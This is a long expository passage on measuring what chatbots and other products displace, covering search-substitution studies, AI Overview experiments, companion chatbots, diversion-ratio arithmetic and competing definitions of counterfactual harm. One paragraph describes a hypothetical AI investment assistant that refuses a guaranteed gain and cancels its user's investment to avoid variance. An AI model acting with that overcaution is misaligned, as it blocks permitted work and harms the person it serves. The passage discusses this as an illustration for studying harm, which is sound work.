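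With browsing records, people don't have to remember what they did or do anything after the first day. Comscore, a company that measures online audiences, gives households free software and other rewards for letting it log the websites they visit on their computers. Researchers can then compare the same household before and after it starts using ChatGPT. The desktop logs leave out phones and everything offline, and they usually show that someone opened a chatbot but not what she asked it. The logs alone also can't show why a household's browsing changed. A woman who starts a degree may take up ChatGPT and double her searches in the same week, both because of the degree.

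Only an experiment deals properly with that last problem. The researcher randomly chooses some users to lose the product, or some non-users to receive it, and compares them with the rest. The two designs can produce different results, because people who have relied on a chatbot for two years may not easily go back to whatever they did before.

Italy came close to a removal experiment in April 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks after an order from the privacy regulator. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also used tools for getting around blocks more, and some of them evidently kept using ChatGPT that way.

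### Whether chatbots replace search engines

The best-studied alternative is the search engine, and the two most-discussed studies seem to contradict each other.

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, used Comscore's desktop records from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, to October 2023. They identified 2,041 adopters, people who used a chatbot in each of three consecutive weeks, and dated each person's adoption to the first of those weeks. They compared each group of adopters with people who would adopt later but hadn't yet, on the theory that later adopters are a better stand-in for earlier ones than people who never adopt. They also adjusted for how much people used their computers, measured by visits to email, news and shopping sites.

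Before adopting a chatbot, these people made about 33 searches a week. In the first three weeks afterward, they made 18 more than expected. From week 3 to week 19, there was no detectable difference. From week 20 on, they made 7 fewer, a drop of 21.7%. Searches containing a question word such as "how" or "why" fell by about a third. Searches for only a website's name hardly changed, which makes sense because the chatbots of 2023 mostly couldn't link to anything.

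The margin of error on the 21.7% runs from almost no decline to a fall of more than 40%. The data also give little basis for a diversion ratio. Adopters' computers made about 35 requests a week to chatbot sites and about 7 fewer searches, which would suggest a ratio of 0.2, but one conversation can generate many requests.

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Search*, using the same company's records. They studied 4,394 desktop users who took up chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024, applied the same three-week rule, and again compared them with people who hadn't yet adopted chatbots. Searches rose around the time of adoption, then drifted down. The number of different websites people visited each week also rose, and stayed above its old level for the 12 weeks of follow-up. Gholami and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that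 chatbots complement search more than they replace it.

The two studies conflict mostly because their follow-up periods differ. Gholami and colleagues stopped at 12 weeks, and the decline that Padilla and colleagues found starts at about 20 weeks. Over the weeks both teams observed, their results for searches are fairly similar, with an early jump that fades. Gholami and colleagues call their estimates for the later weeks too noisy for strong conclusions.

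The shared definition of adoption probably explains much of the jump. People counted as adopters only if they were at their computers in three consecutive weeks, so the definition selects people at a busy time, as Padilla and colleagues say of their own result. Gholami and colleagues add that people may take up a chatbot when they have something complicated to do, such as planning a move, and would have visited more websites anyway. Either way, the jump is poor evidence that chatbots make people search more.

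The teams also studied different people. Anyone Padilla and colleagues followed for 20 weeks must have adopted by about June 2023, before any of Gholami and colleagues' adopters did. Early adopters may have been quicker to give up searching, although the decline persisted when Padilla and colleagues left out the very earliest. The statistical methods also differed, but that probably matters little, since Padilla and colleagues got similar results with the kind of regression Gholami and colleagues used.

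Gholami and colleagues also had data from a browser extension that recorded the whole browsing sessions of 308 Chrome users in 2025. Among people who used chatbots at all, only about 8% of sessions included one, and even fewer included a chatbot but no search engine. Sessions with both included visits to about 21 websites on average, compared with 17 for search alone and about 6 for a chatbot alone.

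This shows that people use both tools, but it is weak evidence about whether one displaces the other. A session ended only after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the typical session with a search engine lasted nearly two hours. Someone who asked ChatGPT about her tax return and then searched for shoes had a "mixed" session, even if the chatbot had replaced every tax search she would have made. People also choose the tool to suit the task, and long, complicated tasks may call for both.

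Newer evidence supports the timing explanation. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed 45,386 American households from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. Households that took up ChatGPT searched a little more at first. By weeks 20 to 30, they were searching less than households that adopted later, by about 39% of their own earlier average.

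But households choose when to adopt, so Shi and colleagues also studied a change whose timing OpenAI chose. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT's search function available to people using ChatGPT without an account. They compared households that had been using ChatGPT this way with households that had been using Google's Gemini. The ChatGPT households used ChatGPT more after that date, but their conventional searches showed no detectable change overall. Those that had searched little before the change cut their searches by about 36%, while the estimate for heavy searchers was positive but imprecise.

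Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* reports that an earlier version of the study used other comparison groups. Households that gained ChatGPT's search function made 9.4% fewer searches when compared with households with no history of using ChatGPT or Claude, and 4.9% fewer when compared with ChatGPT users who gained the function later.

One team, using one company's records, got results ranging from a fall of 39% to no detectable change, mostly because its analyses addressed different questions. The 39% is the fall after people start using ChatGPT, for whatever reason they started. The February comparison measures what happens when existing users get a better version, by which time ChatGPT may already have replaced many of their searches. The second design is more trustworthy, but it can't show what chatbots as a whole have displaced. Together,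 the studies suggest that people who keep using a chatbot for about five months end up searching noticeably less, perhaps by a fifth or more.

Audience overlap figures don't show whether a new AI product is replacing an older one. The analytics firm Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users also visited Google, and interpreted this as a sign that people were using AI in addition to search, not instead of it. But as Search Engine Journal points out, someone who searches Google once a month for a shop's opening hours still counts as a Google user. That person could have moved all her other questions to ChatGPT.

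### Removing the AI summary

Google now often puts an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above its search results. To find out what these answers displace, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension deleted each overview before it appeared and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

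On searches where Google would have shown an overview, people who didn't see it clicked through to outside websites 0.61 times per search, compared with 0.38 for people who did. Overviews cut these clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% according to a later article the two wrote for ProMarket. Every hundred overviews displaced about 23 visits to websites. Where Google wouldn't have shown an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the extension changed nothing else.

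Agarwal and Sen detected no change in the number of searches, but that result is less certain. People without overviews made about 5 fewer searches over the two weeks, from an average of 98, with a margin of error of about 17 either way. Overviews could therefore have changed the number of searches by a tenth without the experiment detecting it.

More than 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one, whereas people would notice losing a whole chatbot. This means that participants weren't deliberately making up for a loss. Their ratings of Google were the same with overviews as without. But the baseline is narrow, because the experiment compares Google with overviews to Google without them, while every participant could still open ChatGPT.

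For other participants in the same experiment, the extension did the reverse and sent all their searches to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. So many of them dropped out or found ways around it that Agarwal and Sen treat the results as exploratory. Stephanie Wang and colleagues ran a similar week-long test in 2026, which Search Engine Journal describes. Their participants had been starting about four search sessions a day, and those sent to AI Mode started about one fewer. The share who used Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo also rose by 11 percentage points. Forcing a product on people can drive a company's own customers to its competitors, an effect that a study of willing adopters would miss.

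### Where the time goes at home

In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) looked beyond searches and clicks to how households' use of their home computers changed once they had ChatGPT. They used Comscore's records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024, and had a language model sort websites into leisure sites and productive ones, such as those for education or job hunting.

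Because people choose whether to adopt ChatGPT, Blank and colleagues used households' browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as an instrument for adoption. Households that already spent much of their time on sites that do what ChatGPT can do were more likely to take it up later. This earlier browsing should affect later leisure browsing only by making a household more likely to adopt ChatGPT, so any later difference in leisure browsing between households with high and low levels of it in 2021 can be attributed to ChatGPT.

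Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing to about four and a half times its previous level, while time on productive tasks, including time spent with ChatGPT, stayed the same. People mostly opened ChatGPT in the middle of productive tasks. The researchers conclude that it made those tasks faster and left more time for leisure, and they estimate the efficiency gain at 76% to 176%.

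The size of the leisure effect is a reason for caution. A household one standard deviation higher on the 2021 measure was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The method divides a small difference in leisure by this small difference in adoption, so it magnifies any part of the leisure difference that has another cause. For example, a family whose children spent the pandemic year of 2021 on homework sites might well have watched more videos on the same computer three years later even without a chatbot. Blank and colleagues control for age, income, region and broad browsing habits, which helps but can't rule this out.

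If time on productive tasks didn't fall, the extra hours of leisure browsing must have come from something that Comscore's software didn't record, such as television, phone use, sleep or time with other people. Schubert's explanation, in UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*, is that ChatGPT makes time online more attractive in general. He infers that these households were getting the same things done faster, because people who spend more time online would normally use some of it to get more done, and these households didn't. That may be right, but a family that moved its evening shows from the television to a laptop has gained no leisure, and a teenager who browses until 2 a.m. gets her extra leisure by sleeping less. Blank and colleagues warn against extending their results to everything people do at home.

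### Friends, family and sleep

Most fears about companion chatbots concern things that leave no browsing record. Surveys show that many people use chatbots for company or comfort. The Pew Research Center reported in February 2026 that 12% of American teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of teenagers, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, used a broad definition of AI companions and found that 72% had tried one and about half used one regularly.

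In the same survey, 80% of the teenagers who used companions spent more time with real friends than with the chatbot. This has almost no bearing on what the chatbot displaced. Suppose a girl used to spend 15 hours a week with her friends and now spends 12 with them and 3 with a companion chatbot. She still spends four times as long with her friends as with the chatbot, but all 3 of the chatbot's hours came from time with them, so the diversion ratio is 1.

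Stated preferences fail for the same reason. People rank friends above chatbots in general, but what they do at a given moment depends on who is available and how much effort each option takes. A boy who much prefers his best friend may talk to a chatbot at one in the morning because the friend is asleep, and the chatbot then replaces sleep, or perhaps an hour of worrying. He may also use it at four in the afternoon because it answers faster than his friend, and then it replaces time with the friend. Someone who prefers the chatbot to people may have had nobody to talk to before using it.

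Another of Common Sense Media's questions came closer to measuring displacement. A third of the teenagers who used AI companions said they had chosen to talk to one instead of a person about something important or serious. But this figure includes anyone who has done so even once, and it relies on teenagers knowing whether they would otherwise have told someone.

Research on social media has got further. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users through advertisements on the site in the autumn of 2018, and asked each how much money it would take to deactivate their account for four weeks. About 61% named a sum below $102. The researchers randomly assigned these people either to be paid for deactivating or to carry on as usual, and checked public profile pages to make sure that the accounts stayed off. More than 90%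 complied.

Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average person. People reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other social media and the rest of the internet. Facebook had been displacing mostly offline activities, and some of its apparent rivals were complements. A study based on browsing records would have found the drop in other internet use but missed the increase in offline activities. People also followed the news less, because they didn't replace the news they had been getting from Facebook.

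The economist Guy Aridor later improved on this measurement by blocking Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones and using software to record how they spent the time, rather than relying on their memory. Participants switched to quite different kinds of apps and also spent less time on their phones.

Evidence like this is scarce for companion chatbots, but the same design could easily be used to study them. Researchers could pay half of a group of regular users to stop for a month, and send everyone phone prompts a few times a day asking what they are doing and with whom. They would then compare how much time the two groups spent with friends, asleep and on other apps. Dividing each difference by the time the paid group had been spending with the chatbot would give the diversion ratios. Researchers would have to decide whether to block one companion app or all of them, since users who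 lose one may open another.

The results would still be uncertain for the users people worry about most, those most attached to their companion chatbots. Allcott and colleagues left out the 39% of users who wanted more than $102 to stop using Facebook, presumably including those most attached to it. Taking a companion away from very attached users could also harm them. When the company behind Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic role play in February 2023, many users described their feelings as grief. The month after such a loss would be a poor guide to how these users would have lived if they had never started using a companion.

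Granting access to new users at random avoids that problem, and it is still possible because about half of American adults haven't used a chatbot. Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, which Search Engine Journal cites, found that 49% had ever used one. But adults who still haven't tried a chatbot may differ from the people who talk to one every night.

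## Calculating harm when a product replaces several things

A new product usually displaces several activities at once, and it may be better than some of them and worse than others. An assessor who has estimated the diversion ratios can combine the separate comparisons into one figure by weighting each by its share:

net harm = Σ p(b) × [H(product) − H(b)]

The sum covers every displaced activity b, where p(b) is the diversion ratio for b, counted in hours, and H is harm per hour. A negative result means people are better off with the product. If the list of activities is complete, net harm is the product's harm minus the weighted average harm of the activities it replaced.

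The result depends only on differences between the scores. Adding ten points to every H would leave it unchanged, so the assessor doesn't have to define a harmless hour.

### The talking toy in numbers

Suppose an hour with the talking toy causes 5 points of harm, an hour on a tablet 7, an hour of playing alone 3, and an hour with a caregiver 0. These numbers and the two sets of shares below are invented.

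| Displaced activity | Toy minus activity | Share in town A | Contribution | Share in town B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 5 − 7 = −2 | 60% | −1.2 | 70% | −1.4 |
| Playing alone | 5 − 3 = +2 | 20% | +0.4 | 20% | +0.4 |
| Caregiver | 5 − 0 = +5 | 20% | +1.0 | 10% | +0.5 |
| **Net harm per hour** | | | **+0.2** | | **−0.5** |

The toy does a little harm in town A and some good in town B. The only difference is that a tenth of the toy's hours replace time with a caregiver in A and time on the tablet in B.

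If playing alone stays at 20%, the toy is exactly as harmful as what it replaces when the caregiver's share c satisfies 7 × (0.8 − c) + 3 × 0.2 = 5, which gives c = 1.2 ÷ 7, or about 17%. A survey of 200 parents would measure a share of that size with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. So even an assessor who knew all four harm scores exactly might be unable to tell from the survey whether the toy was harmful. The scores matter just as much, since the toy would be harmful in both towns if the tablet scored 6 instead of 7.

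### Different children and longer hours

A 20% caregiver share could mean that every child gives up twelve minutes of conversation for each hour with the toy, or that one child in five gives up the whole hour and the others give up none. The formula gives the same answer for both. In the first case, if the other shares are also the same for everyone, every child in town A is 0.2 points worse off. In the second, most children gain 2 points and a fifth lose 5.

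Harm scores also vary between homes, which can change the total. Suppose the caregiver's score of 0 is an average of −3 in homes where the adult chats and reads aloud (a negative score means that the hour does good) and +3 in homes where the adult is exhausted and snaps at the child. If all the caregiver time that the toy displaces in town A comes from the chatty homes, net harm rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If it all comes from the exhausted homes, net harm falls to −0.4, which makes the toy beneficial. Multiplying an average share by an average score misses this variation, so it is better to calculate net harm for each type of household and then average the results, giving more weight to households that use the toy more.

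Later hours of use may displace different activities from the first. Suppose a child's first hour with the toy each day replaces other activities in the same shares as in town B, for a benefit of 0.5. If she plays for a second hour, and 30% of that time comes from the tablet, 30% from playing alone and 40% from time with a caregiver, the second hour does 2 points of harm. Two hours a day then do her a net 1.5 points of harm, even if the toy itself is no worse in the second hour. Some of the extra time may also come from activities that weren't on the list, such as sleep, which the assessor would have to add.

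### Head Start

Economists have used the same arithmetic to study the benefits of preschool. Kline and Walters (2016), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, reanalyzed a large experiment on Head Start, the biggest early childhood education program in the United States, which serves mostly poor families. The experimenters had randomly offered places to some applicants and not to others, so comparing the two groups shows what Head Start did relative to whatever families would have arranged otherwise.

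About a third of the children who attended Head Start because they were offered a place would otherwise have gone to another preschool, and the rest would have been at home. Kline and Walters estimated that Head Start raised test scores by about 0.37 standard deviations for the children who would have been at home. For the others, the estimate was −0.09, which was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Weighting the two estimates by each group's share gives an average gain of roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

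The lottery alone could give only the average effect, since nobody can see which winners would otherwise have stayed at home. Kline and Walters separated the two effects by comparing places and families where the offer drew children mainly from home with those where it drew them mainly from other preschools. They also had to model why families choose as they do, so the two separate estimates are less reliable than the average.

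The average of 0.2 is specific to that mix of families. In a city where nearly every poor child already attends a decent preschool, the same program with the same teachers would probably raise scores very little. Similarly, an AI tutor that did well in a trial among pupils who had no other help could add little at a school that already employs tutors.

Displacement also changes the costs. Many of the rival preschools received public money, so when a child moved to Head Start, the government saved some of what it had been spending on her there. When Kline and Walters counted those savings, Head Start's benefits comfortably exceeded its costs under a wide range of assumptions. An analyst who noticed only that a third of the children gained little would have undervalued the program.

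### Early television

American cities got television at different times, partly by accident. The Second World War halted station construction, and from September 1948 to April 1952 the government issued no new licenses while it worked out how to stop neighboring stations from interfering with each other. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) used these delays to estimate how early viewing affected children.

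The study used test scores from more than 300,000 students who were in grades 6, 9 and 12 in 1965. In a city where television arrived in 1948, students in all three grades had grown up with it. In a city where it arrived in 1954, the sixth graders had always had it, but the twelfth graders had lived without it until they were six. If early viewing did lasting damage, those twelfth graders should have done unusually well compared with the younger students in their city.

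Each additional year of television before school age raised average test scores by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations. That is too small to distinguish from zero, but the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.03. Comparing heavy viewers with light viewers would have been much less informative, because Gentzkow and Shapiro, using the same survey, could make the correlation between viewing and test scores positive by adjusting for family background but not wealth, or negative by adjusting for wealth but not family background.

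A 1959 survey measured what television displaced by comparing two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First graders in that town watched for about 100 minutes a day. They spent 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio than first graders in the other town, 33 fewer playing, 20 fewer reading and watching movies, and 13 fewer asleep. Those losses add up to 101 minutes, which accounts for all the viewing and implies diversion ratios of about 0.35, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.13. In an earlier survey of 622 children in Boston, those with television spent about an hour and a half more per day on media of all kinds than those without, so television had replaced much more than radio and movies.

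The effect on test scores depended on the child's home. A year of television raised average scores by 0.04 standard deviations for children whose mothers hadn't finished high school, and by 0.01 for the rest. Gentzkow and Shapiro also used each family's characteristics to predict how much the parents had read to the child. Near the bottom of that scale, a year of television raised scores by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations, about as much as a year of the Abecedarian Project, a full-day program for poor children that began in infancy. Near the top, the estimated effect was slightly negative. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the decline in the effect as predicted reading increases is significant.

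Gentzkow and Shapiro attribute this pattern to displacement, meaning that a child loses more from an hour of television if her parents would otherwise have spent it reading to her. The explanation fits well, but they did not observe what any particular child gave up, and homes where parents read more differ in many other ways. They studied long-term test scores and 1950s television, so their results provide little evidence about violence, obesity or the effects of tablets today.

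Children also seem to have watched more television in the homes where it helped more. A year of exposure raised scores by 0.05 among students whose backgrounds predicted above-average viewing, and had no effect among the others. Television's average effect therefore looks better when weighted by hours watched than when every child counts equally. The opposite could easily be true of a companion chatbot, if its heaviest users give up the most valuable company to talk to it.

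### How an average can hide harm

Gentzkow and Shapiro could see that effects differed between homes because they had data on the homes. If nobody has recorded the trait that separates the people who gain from the people who lose, the gains offset the losses in the average, and the losses can't be seen. Richens and colleagues designed their definition of harm to count those losses.

The definition works person by person. Take someone who used the product, note how she fared, and estimate how she would have fared under the default action. If she would have been better off under the default, the difference is her harm. If not, her harm is zero. Averaging over everyone gives

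expected harm = average of max[0, U(default) − U(product)],

where U, her utility, is a number for how well things turn out for her. Expected benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. One person's gain never cancels another's loss.

Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default action when asking whether a medicine is harmful, and standard clinical practice when asking whether a doctor was negligent.

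In their example of two drugs with equal survival rates, the expected harm is zero for the first and 10% for the second. They assume three hidden traits. Half of the patients are robust and would recover without treatment. Independently of that, 40% are resistant to the first drug, and 20% have a fatal allergy to the second. The only patients who die on the first drug are those who are resistant and not robust. They make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the total and would have died anyway. The second drug kills the allergic 20%, half of whom are robust, so 10% of all patients die who would have recovered without treatment.

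That 10% depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are unrelated. If every allergic patient were also robust, the figure would be 20%, and if none were, it would be zero. Survival rates would be the same in all these cases, so the results of a trial that records only who survives are consistent with any harm between 0 and 20% for either drug.

The same split applies to the toy in town B, if each child gives up just one activity. The net benefit of 0.5 points per hour is then 1.4 points of benefit minus 0.9 points of harm, and 30% of the children are worse off. Richens and colleagues allow a decision-maker to give harm extra weight. Anyone who counts a point of harm as worse than about 1.6 points of benefit would reject this toy. Giving harm that much weight seems reasonable for a nursery buying toys for other people's children. A mother who knows that the toy would replace her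 own daughter's tablet time has less reason to do so.

Giving up a little average benefit can sometimes prevent most of the harm. Richens and colleagues used a statistical model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, to compare different doses with no drug at all. Compared with the dose that had the best average result, a somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have done untreated. A daily time limit on a companion chatbot might work similarly if most of the harm came from the last hour of very long sessions, but that would need evidence.

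Counting harm is also different from counting bad outcomes. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment and tries to limit variation in her returns. It never chooses a trade that would add a guaranteed $10, because the trade wouldn't reduce the variation, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels her investment altogether. It treats ordinary market losses as though it had caused them. Similarly, if regulators judge a chatbot company by how many of its users attempt suicide, the company has an incentive to turn away the most troubled people, including those the chatbot was helping.

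### A default action or a default level

Beckers and colleagues also make harm depend on a default, but their default is a level of utility, not an action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves her below the default level and some alternative would have left her better off. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they measure the harm by taking the lower of the default and the utility she would have had under the alternative, then subtracting her actual utility. If there are several alternatives, they use the largest difference.

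One of their examples is a restaurant tip. Custom sets the default at 20% of the bill, so a customer who leaves 10% harms the waiter by the missing 10%, and one who leaves 20% does no harm, even if either could have afforded to leave 50%.

The two definitions can give different results for the same child. Suppose children can normally expect an hour at least as good as playing alone, which scores 3, and that blocks are within reach. For a child who would otherwise have used the tablet, the toy is a benefit of 2 points under Richens and colleagues' definition, with the displaced activity as the default. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, it is a harm of 2 points, because she ended up below the level she could expect and the blocks would have prevented that. For a child who would otherwise have been with her father, the harm is 5 points under the first definition but only 2 under the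 second, which doesn't count anything above the level she could expect.

A default level is therefore suited to disputes about what people are owed, and a default action to deciding whether to adopt the product. But if the default level were moved from 3 to 5, the toy would count as harmless to every child in town, even though the children would do the same things as before.

Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition classifies too many things as harmful. In the drug example, the first drug counts as harmful because some patients who die on it would have lived on the second. If survival is the default, each drug harms 16% of patients by this measure, since four in five of those who die on either drug would have survived on the other. Doctors don't usually call a drug harmful because a different one would have worked better. For the design question, however, an assessor does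 want a comparison with something better.

Their other counterexample is harder to answer. Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he'd had a club. Eve's robbery should count as a harm, so Bob's default level must be higher than his level when robbed. But then Alice has harmed him too, merely by keeping her own clubs. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that could have built a tool for spotting phone scams, but didn't, has harmed everyone phone scammers rob.

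Beckers and colleagues' definition also differs in practice, because it requires checking every alternative in every relevant combination of circumstances. They expect this to be manageable, since models built to answer questions about harm usually have few variables. It is manageable for a toy that replaces three activities, but it would be much harder for a chatbot with thousands of possible filter settings.

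### Three options that run in a circle

Harm is harder to compare when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe three hypothetical treatments for latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet made the patient ill. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Result for patients, with rank |
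|---|---|
| None | One-sixth die (1); five-sixths still have the latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop tuberculosis that resists even strong drugs (2); half recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths develop tuberculosis that resists weak drugs (3); one-sixth recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose. She will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most of her patients worse off than if she had never treated them.

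This happens because the rule counts patients without weighting them by how much each one gains or loses, so preventing a death counts the same as preventing nausea.

Software companies could make the same mistake. They often test an update by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with users of the current version. Suppose three successive versions of a companion chatbot produced outcomes in the same proportions as the three treatments. A random user of the second version would do better than a random user of the first 58% of the time, and the third version would beat the second equally often. But the first would beat the third 69% of the time. If the company compared each update only with the version before it, it could release both in good faith and leave most people worse off. Also comparing each new version with the original would reveal the problem.

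Sawant and Stensrud recommend scoring each outcome and comparing the treatments' average scores. Each treatment then has a single number, so the ranking can't be circular, but it depends on the scores chosen. One of their scales rates both kinds of cure far above everything else, and strong antibiotics average 6.0, weak ones 5.0 and no treatment 4.2. Another scale rates latent infection nearly as good as a cure, and the order reverses, with no treatment averaging 6.7, weak antibiotics 5.8 and strong ones 5.0. Both scales are consistent with the ranking of the six outcomes, and Sawant and Stensrud note that suitable scores could put the treatments in any order. The net-harm formula has the same weakness. Two people who agree that a caregiver is better than blocks and blocks are better than a tablet can still disagree about whether the toy is harmful.

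A defender of Richens and colleagues can reply that their definition already weighs each loss by its size. A person's loss in going from the first option to the third is never greater than the sum of her losses on the two steps. So however much extra weight harm gets, if the benefits of each step outweigh its harms, the benefits of the whole move do too, and no circle can arise.

That reply works, but it has the drawback of favoring whichever treatment came first. If the six outcomes score 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5, and every switch hurts somebody. Anyone who gives harm even slightly more weight than benefit would then refuse every switch. With products, the same caution favors whatever people already use, including a bad product that arrived early.

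### Whether anyone needs the counterfactual

Some statisticians prefer to avoid claims about what would have happened to each individual. Their main opponents on this point, Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, describe a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In an experiment, the drug lowers the death rate among men by 28 percentage points. Mueller and Pearl combine this result with records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and deduce that 21% of men would die if they took it but survive if they didn't. They take this as evidence that good decisions require counterfactual reasoning, since the experiment alone shows only a large benefit.

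Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, find the same danger using ordinary methods. They divide the men by whether each would have chosen to take the drug. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 points among the 70% who would have taken it and raises the rate by 70 points among the 30% who would have refused it. The second group accounts for the missing 21% (30% of men times 70 points). This analysis also shows which men shouldn't take the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud then prove that, with the same data, the two approaches always agree on whether the data reveal any harm.

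The proof concerns detecting harm, so it doesn't settle how much harm there is. In the earlier two-drug example, a trial that records only survival wouldn't reveal the second drug's harm under either approach. Richens and colleagues can say that doctors often know about allergies from other sources, and that a causal model uses this knowledge. They also prove that any rule based only on outcome statistics will, under some change of circumstances, choose a needlessly harmful action. The other side can answer that doctors who know about an allergy can test for it and report results for allergic patients separately. The two sides still disagree about harm that no measurable trait predicts. The statistician Philip Dawid doubts that sorting people by such unobservable responses can tell us anything about the real world.

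The statisticians' approach suggests a simple way to improve experiments on AI products. Before assigning participants to groups, researchers can ask each one whether she would choose the product and what she would do without it, then report the effects separately for each answer. A school might learn that an AI tutor helps the pupils who would have asked for it and sets back those who wouldn't. It could then offer the tutor to everyone without requiring anyone to use it, an option the average result alone would not have suggested.

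Questions about individual responsibility are harder to answer without counterfactuals. Suppose that in a randomized experiment, 5% of a chatbot's users are hospitalized, compared with 2% of the control group. The experiment can't identify which users would have avoided hospital without the chatbot. But of every 5 hospitalized users, at most 2 would have been hospitalized anyway, so the probability that a randomly chosen one would have avoided it is at least 60%. A court deciding whether the chatbot more likely than not caused her injury could use that figure, as long as the control group spent its time the way she would have without the chatbot.

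## How widespread use changes the alternatives

When assessors ask what a user would have done without a chatbot, they usually assume that everyone else still has one. This is an individual baseline. A collective baseline assumes that nobody has the product. The two baselines can give opposite answers for a product that people use with each other or to keep up with each other. They give the same answer for a product like a razor, because the quality of a shave doesn't depend on how many other people own razors.

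### Leaving alone and leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured both baselines among American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked TikTok or Instagram users how much they would have to be paid to quit the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. Then they described a much larger study that would pay all participating students at the same university to quit, and asked for a price again. Finally, they asked each student to choose whether the whole group, including herself, would quit, and how much money she would accept or give up in making that choice.

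| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| She alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| She does, after the researchers have asked her fellow students to leave too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The usual measure compares having TikTok with being the only person without it, and by that measure the app is worth $55 a month to its average user in this group. Compared with a campus where nobody has TikTok, having it leaves her $24 worse off. Her life with TikTok is the same in both comparisons, so the $79 difference must be what she would lose by being the only person without it. Students who didn't use TikTok provide a rough check on that figure. They would pay $65 on average for the others to quit, but if being left out did them no harm, the app's existence should make no difference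 to them.

Many students who use TikTok every day would prefer that it did not exist, so their use is poor evidence that it benefits them. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked such students why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. The 2018 experiment that paid people to leave Facebook used an individual baseline, because participants left while their friends stayed on the site.

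The dollar figures are less certain than the contrast. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the apps more, though 39% of the Instagram users who refused also said they would prefer a world without it. No one observed a campus without TikTok, either. The researchers had said they would run the large study if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but that study never took place. Still, students who answered the same questions about map apps valued them even when everyone would lose them, so neither the design of the questions nor a general dislike of technology fully explains the result.

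What people do instead of using a product also depends on whether other people stop using it too. In January 2025, days before a US ban on TikTok was due to begin, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues asked 900 young users how much they would need to be paid to give up another app if they had already lost TikTok (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, 2025). If they alone lost TikTok, about as many valued Snapchat less as valued it more, but if everyone lost it, those who valued Snapchat more clearly outnumbered the rest who changed their valuation. Snapchat is mainly for messaging, so it becomes more useful when friends have moved there too.

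The same team followed more than 800 University of Chicago undergraduates who agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps, compared with 0.9 to 4.1 in earlier experiments on individuals. The study had no randomized control group, so something else may have caused some of the increase. Still, a diversion ratio measured one user at a time may give a badly wrong estimate of what would happen if a product disappeared.

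Parents seem to face a similar trap with AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 parents of teenagers on what they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model for their child's schoolwork. Parents offered over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers used AI than if 20% did. Some parents also read about a field experiment in which pupils' quantitative reasoning scores fell by nearly 20% once they had to work without AI. These parents became more pessimistic about AI's effects but would pay about as much as before. However, 57% of them preferred a world where no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. Unlike the choices about TikTok, this preference was hypothetical.

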